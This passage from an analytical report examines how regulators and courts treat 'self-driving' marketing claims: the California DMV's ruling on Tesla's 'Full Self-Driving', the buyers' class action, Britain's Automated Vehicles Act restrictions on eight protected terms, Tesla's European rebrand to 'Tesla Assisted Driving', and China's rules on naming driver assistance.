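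The DMV's acceptance of "(Supervised)" is hard to reconcile with its position in 2022, when it said that a disclaimer could not cure a label it contradicted. In SAE's terms, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a contradiction. The best argument for the new name is that it includes the warning, so buyers who never read the small print will still see it. That is an improvement, but the department cited no evidence in its announcements that buyers understand the longer name correctly. Cox also seems to have been less satisfied than the DMV. Cox noted Tesla's changes of wording and wrote that it would be no burden to make the company clarify further that its cars do not drive themselves.

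### Tesla's challenge to the finding

Tesla's complaint against the DMV is dated 13 February 2026, one day before the 60 days ran out. Tesla asks the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate an order that "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Its main argument, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, is that the DMV presented no evidence that California consumers were actually confused. Tesla also repeats its points about the warnings and the department's long silence. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so the finding still stands.

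A company may reasonably change a name to avoid a month without sales and still dispute that it broke the law, although Electrek calls it contradictory to comply with an order and then sue over it. Tesla also has a practical reason to want the finding removed, since people suing it over crashes could cite it. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash with Enhanced Autopilot engaged, and a federal judge upheld the $243 million judgment in February 2026. A verdict about one crash can't establish what buyers generally believed, so Electrek goes too far in treating it as proof that the marketing misled drivers.

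### The buyers' suit

A group of Tesla buyers has had less success than the DMV in a case over many of the same promises. One of the original complaints, *Battiato v. Tesla, Inc. et al*, alleged that the names "Autopilot", "Enhanced Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were deceptive. In May 2024 the federal court in San Francisco narrowed the case to Tesla's statement that its cars already had the hardware needed for full self-driving and Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country.

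Thomas LoSavio, who represents the other buyers, paid Tesla $8,000 in early 2017 for Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. LoSavio says that both statements influenced the purchase and that the software should have arrived within a year or two. Tesla doesn't dispute that it has yet to deliver the cross-country drive. LoSavio also presented evidence that Tesla had never applied to deploy a Level 3 or higher vehicle in California, a step required before a fully self-driving car can be approved.

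To sue on behalf of thousands of people, LoSavio had to show that the important questions had the same answers for all of them. The test for whether a statement would mislead a reasonable consumer is objective, so the answer is the same for every buyer, but some buyers may have seen the statement and others not. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin accepted that nearly all of them had seen the hardware claim. She based this on how Tesla sells cars (*In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Tesla has no independent dealers and buys no conventional advertising, and the Autopilot page of its website, which carried the claim from October 2016 to August 2024, was the main source of detailed information. People spending thousands of dollars on the package would therefore very probably have read it.

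Tesla replied with traffic data showing only a few thousand monthly visits to that page. This did not persuade Lin, because the data had large gaps and did not show what share of Full Self-Driving buyers had visited. But she did not accept that all buyers had seen the cross-country prediction. Musk had made it only a few times, and two of the tweets drew about 2,000 and 300 engagements.

Lin also considered Tesla's disclosures to buyers that the full functions depended on validation and regulatory approval, according to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), a digest of her order. She reasoned that a buyer could believe these disclosures and still believe that the car had the right hardware, because warnings about what the car could do today did not contradict a claim about what its hardware would eventually allow.

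On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the class certification. The three judges held that what buyers had seen before they paid raised too many individual questions, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether the hardware claim was false, and the case remains pending. The drivers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for certifying such classes, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

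This ruling is consistent with Cox's decision because the DMV had less to prove. The department only had to show that a licensed company had published an untrue or misleading advertisement, without tracing it to particular buyers or showing what they had lost. Cox found that Tesla had broken the law but declined to order restitution because the case had established no quantifiable financial harm. To win refunds as a group, the buyers must connect the statement to every member.

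A class action about the name itself would have avoided part of this difficulty, since everyone who bought the "Full Self-Driving" package would have seen those words. Tesla could still have argued that buyers understood them differently.

Tesla's disclosures helped it against investors, who had to meet another test. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by two Michigan pension funds over Tesla's statements about autonomous driving. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025), the judges reasoned that because Tesla had said its technology needed a "fully attentive driver", Musk's safety claims, read fairly, meant that a driver with the technology was safer than a driver without it. The judges read Musk's claims together with Tesla's qualifications, whereas Cox asked what a car buyer would understand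 from a name on a website.

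## Britain and Europe: rules on who may use the words

From 7 January 2027, no business may use any of eight restricted terms to sell a car to the public in Great Britain unless the government has recognised that car as self-driving. Britain set these limits in advance, whereas California's DMV took more than four years to rule that Tesla's wording was misleading.

### Two offences

The rule rests on the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which creates two marketing offences. Under section 78, a business commits an offence if it uses a protected term (a "restricted term" in the Act) to promote or supply an unauthorised vehicle and directs the message at people who use the vehicle or might do so. The section also covers equipment and software, such as a kit that supposedly makes an ordinary car self-driving. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the term misled anyone.

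Section 79 covers any commercial communication, whatever words it uses, that is likely to confuse road users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel "autonomously, safely and legally". *Automated vehicles*, a June 2025 consultation paper from the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), gives examples. A carmaker's advertisement showing an unauthorised model operating without a driver would be an offence, and so would a similar advertisement ostensibly for insurance.

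Whether a company may use the eight terms depends mainly on whether the government has approved the vehicle, and only a little on technical accuracy or what buyers believed. Under section 79, a court must assume that an unauthorised vehicle can't drive itself, however well it performs. CCAV says that under section 78 a television advertisement could be illegal even if it truthfully stated that the maker had applied for authorisation to let the car drive itself, because viewers may remember the car's association with self-driving and miss the detail. The same statement would be legal in a press release about a car not yet on the market.

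The maximum penalty is two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. Managers who consented to the offence or let it happen through neglect are personally liable. The government can also ask a civil court for an injunction. A large carmaker may face a greater risk from general consumer law. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the same advertisement could breach a separate consumer statute, under which the competition authority can impose a penalty of up to 10% of global turnover without first going to court.

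### An official meaning for "self-driving"

The eight protected terms are "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". Grammatical variants such as "self-driven" are also protected.

"Automated" and "autonomous" are protected more narrowly than the other terms because carmakers apply them to many parts of a car. The Department for Transport's *The Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026), the draft on which the government consulted, restricted the two words only as descriptions of a whole vehicle. The final rule also restricts their use to describe a vehicle's overall driving functionality or capability, according to Pinsent Masons' *Car makers face 'self-driving' marketing restrictions in Britain*. The addition probably closes a loophole, since a carmaker might otherwise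 have advertised a car's "autonomous capability" and argued that the phrase didn't describe the car itself.

The list rests on a statutory test. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. It must also be able to do this safely and legally. The test draws the line roughly where SAE separates Level 2 from Level 3, but manufacturers assign SAE levels, whereas in Britain the Secretary of State for Transport authorises the vehicle.

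Waymo gave up "self-driving" and SAE advises against it, but Britain kept the word and gave it one meaning. The Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies that recommended the offences, looked for the terms most likely to make people think they could stop watching the road, rather than for the best vocabulary. The resulting list treats "self-driving" and "autonomous" alike, so a company gains nothing in British law by switching from the first to the second, as Waymo did.

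A car can meet the official definition of "self-driving" even if it drives itself for only part of a journey, say on motorways, and its owner must drive the rest. A lawful advertisement for a "self-driving" car could therefore lead a buyer to expect too much. The offences also don't cover academic discussion or companies' communications with investors, so the public will keep seeing the words used more loosely.

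For some months, almost no car advertisements may be able to use the words lawfully. In 2025, CCAV was aiming to have the full authorisation system running in the second half of 2027. Until the authorisation procedure is in force, only vehicles the government has listed as self-driving under a 2018 law qualify.

### The consultation

CCAV's case for the list began with surveys of public confusion. Thatcham Research, a British motor research centre, found that 53% of British drivers in 2018 and 52% in 2022 thought they could already buy a car that could drive itself. In a government survey of 4,027 people in 2023, half didn't know whether a vehicle could legally drive itself in Britain, and another 26% wrongly thought it could. These figures don't show that marketing caused the confusion. To make that link, CCAV relied on research in which drivers admitted that they rarely consult the Highway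 Code, the official guide to British road rules. CCAV concluded that the media, advertising and branding shape drivers' understanding instead.

The consultation ran from 10 June to 1 September 2025. Simon Lightwood, the roads minister, later wrote to Parliament's Transport Committee that most respondents had welcomed the plan, including insurers, road safety groups and major developers of automated vehicles (summarised in Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses*, 2026). The developers' support is unsurprising, since the rules will reserve the most attractive words for companies that win authorisation. The European Transport Safety Council cited a safety concern, "mode confusion", in which drivers wrongly believe that an assistance system can fully control the car (ETSC, 2025).

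The objections mostly concerned scope. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, asked the government not to restrict any terms beyond those proposed, or the names of individual features. It also considered the confusion offence risky unless the government defined it more tightly. ITS UK (2025), which represents the transport technology industry, argued that any official symbol for self-driving vehicles needed at least European agreement, partly because cars constantly cross the border between Ireland and Northern Ireland.

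The government largely agreed about features. Lightwood said companies may still advertise "automated windscreen wipers", according to Solicitors Journal's *New regulations protect terms for vehicles*. Lightwood also declined to add "robotaxi" and "AI driver", which some respondents had suggested, to the list of protected terms, and left both to section 79. This keeps the list short but relies more on the section 79 offence, which techUK considered too vague. The government says only that it is considering further guidance.

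Ministers first hoped to have the rules in force in early 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lightwood laid the regulations before Parliament on 7 July 2026, and the period for objections ended on 17 October with the regulations intact, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026).

### Four phrases under the rules

A business that uses the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to sell an unauthorised car to British drivers will commit the section 78 offence. CCAV considered a nearly identical case, in which a company calls a model "self-driving" but adds that it operates "under human supervision", and concluded that the caveat makes no difference. Promising "future self-driving capability, subject to regulatory approval" would not help either. California's DMV, by contrast, accepted "(Supervised)" as a sufficient correction.

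There is some evidence that adding "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" helps people understand the name. In *What Does It Mean?*, Moss, Behailu and Jordan (2026) report a survey of 2,186 people across the United Kingdom, which they carried out for the government in March 2025. They asked what a person in the driver's seat may do while "Autopilot", "Co-pilot", "Full Self-Driving" or "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is on. Most people knew that the person may not sleep, drink alcohol, use a hand-held phone or watch television. "Full Self-Driving" produced the most wrong or unsure answers on all of these points, so "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" did better. Moss and colleagues still count the longer name among those the public did not understand well.

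In the same survey, "Autopilot" caused the most confusion about whether drivers may take their hands off the wheel. Yet it is not a protected term. CCAV thought a company might be able to use such a brand name without misleading anyone, so it left the name to be covered by the confusion offence. "Autopilot", which Tesla had to give up in California, therefore remains lawful in Britain if the rest of the marketing is clear. Britain has banned outright "Full Self-Driving", which Tesla was able to keep in California.

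Tesla's American website, which uses the longer name, is a harder case because a company can commit these offences from anywhere in the world. The company has a defence if it aims the wording only at people outside Great Britain and takes all reasonable precautions to make that clear to British visitors.

The phrase "autonomous emergency braking" remains legal because "autonomous" describes one feature, not the car or its overall driving ability. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) adds that the description must not suggest the vehicle is self-driving. SAE doesn't count emergency braking as driving automation, but CCAV found that the phrase was widely used and confused nobody.

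The word **"robotaxi"** is not on the list, so whether its use is legal depends on the whole message. An advertisement telling private buyers that their supervised car is a "robotaxi" would probably be an offence under section 79, because it suggests that the car can drive without their supervision. A company that uses the word for a taxi service is speaking mainly to passengers, and its position is much the same as in the next case.

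Applications for a British pilot scheme for driverless taxis opened in May 2026, and the government expected the first passenger services later that year, before the full authorisation system is in place. Calling a taxi in the pilot "fully autonomous" applies a protected term, "autonomous", to the whole vehicle, which may be neither authorised nor listed. The 2025 draft regulations had no exception for pilots, and the law firms Morgan Lewis and Simmons & Simmons list none in their summaries of the final version.

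The company is protected because the Act restricts marketing only when it is directed at an "end-user", meaning someone who uses the vehicle on the road for purposes unconnected with the business of developing, making or supplying it. Following older court cases, CCAV takes "use" to require some element of controlling, managing or operating the vehicle. A passenger does none of these things, and a safety driver is working on the vehicle's development. CCAV therefore concluded that a developer may advertise a "self-driving trial" with a safety driver aboard. Removing the safety driver should, if anything, strengthen the argument, because the car would then have no driver who might stop watching the road because of the phrase.

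Section 79 gives operators less reassurance than CCAV suggests. Section 78, when it deals with vehicles, requires the marketing to be directed at users of "the vehicle" on offer, but section 79 requires only that it be directed at users of "a road vehicle", which could be any vehicle. A poster for a driverless taxi will reach many ordinary motorists. If it convinces them that an unauthorised taxi can legally drive itself, the wording of section 79 seems to cover the poster, because the court must assume that the taxi can't. CCAV treats both offences as irrelevant to trials of such taxis, which fits the offences' purpose of keeping drivers attentive. But the courts have yet to interpret the Act, and a cautious operator would want the guidance that ministers are considering.

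### Tesla's new name in Europe

In early October 2026, Tesla began calling Full Self-Driving (Supervised) "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites and in its online owner's manuals, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Drops 'Full Self-Driving' Name For 'Assisted Driving' In Europe*. TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reported that the change also applies in Britain, where the old name becomes illegal in marketing three months later.

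Tesla wanted European approval for the system, and the name had become an obstacle. Salisbury (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* that Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, called the name "misleading", and that the ministry argued the system does not take over the full driving task. SAE places the system at Level 2 for essentially the same reason. Salisbury suggests that the new name could help Tesla win approval in the EU and Britain, together with a new series of amendments to UN Regulation 171, the international rules for this kind of driver assistance.

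Some regulators had approved the system despite its old name. The Dutch vehicle authority did so in April 2026 while stating that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving", and seven other EU countries followed before Tesla changed the name. Approving a product while contradicting its name was an awkward compromise, and the remaining countries no longer have to make it.

Tesla changed the name only in Europe. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), a Bloomberg report, noted that the American site still used the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Neither Bloomberg nor Carscoops described any change to the software at the time. The European version was already more restrictive than the American one when the Dutch approved it, so the two names refer to different versions of the software, but drivers must supervise both.

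A better name has not been enough to win EU-wide approval for Tesla's system. The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must also make safety-related changes first, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. The committee of member states that decides such matters discussed the system at two meetings without voting. Its next meeting is on 15 December 2026, after a postponement that Reuters reported in The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Faisal (2026) noted in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the draft agenda lists a possible vote for the first time.

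EU-level approval of Tesla's assisted driving technology needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, which must also represent 65% of the EU's population. By late November, nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch with national approvals. France then announced that it would vote in favour, as Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported on 4 December. France's vote is especially useful to Tesla because the country has a large population.

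### China

China acted earlier than Britain, and its rules took less time to have an effect. CCAV reports that in February 2025 China's industry ministry prohibited carmakers from naming or marketing driver assistance in a way that suggested autonomous driving. On 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 using an assistance mode called "Navigation on Autopilot" was involved in a crash that killed three students. On 16 April, the ministry issued further guidance against advertising driver assistance as "autonomous driving", "smart driving" or "intelligent driving". The last two phrases are vaguer than anything on Britain's list, and a British prosecutor would have to show that they were likely to confuse people. Xiaomi renamed its "Pilot Pro" system "Assisted Driving Pro", and other Chinese manufacturers made similar changes, more than a year before Tesla adopted almost the same wording in Europe.
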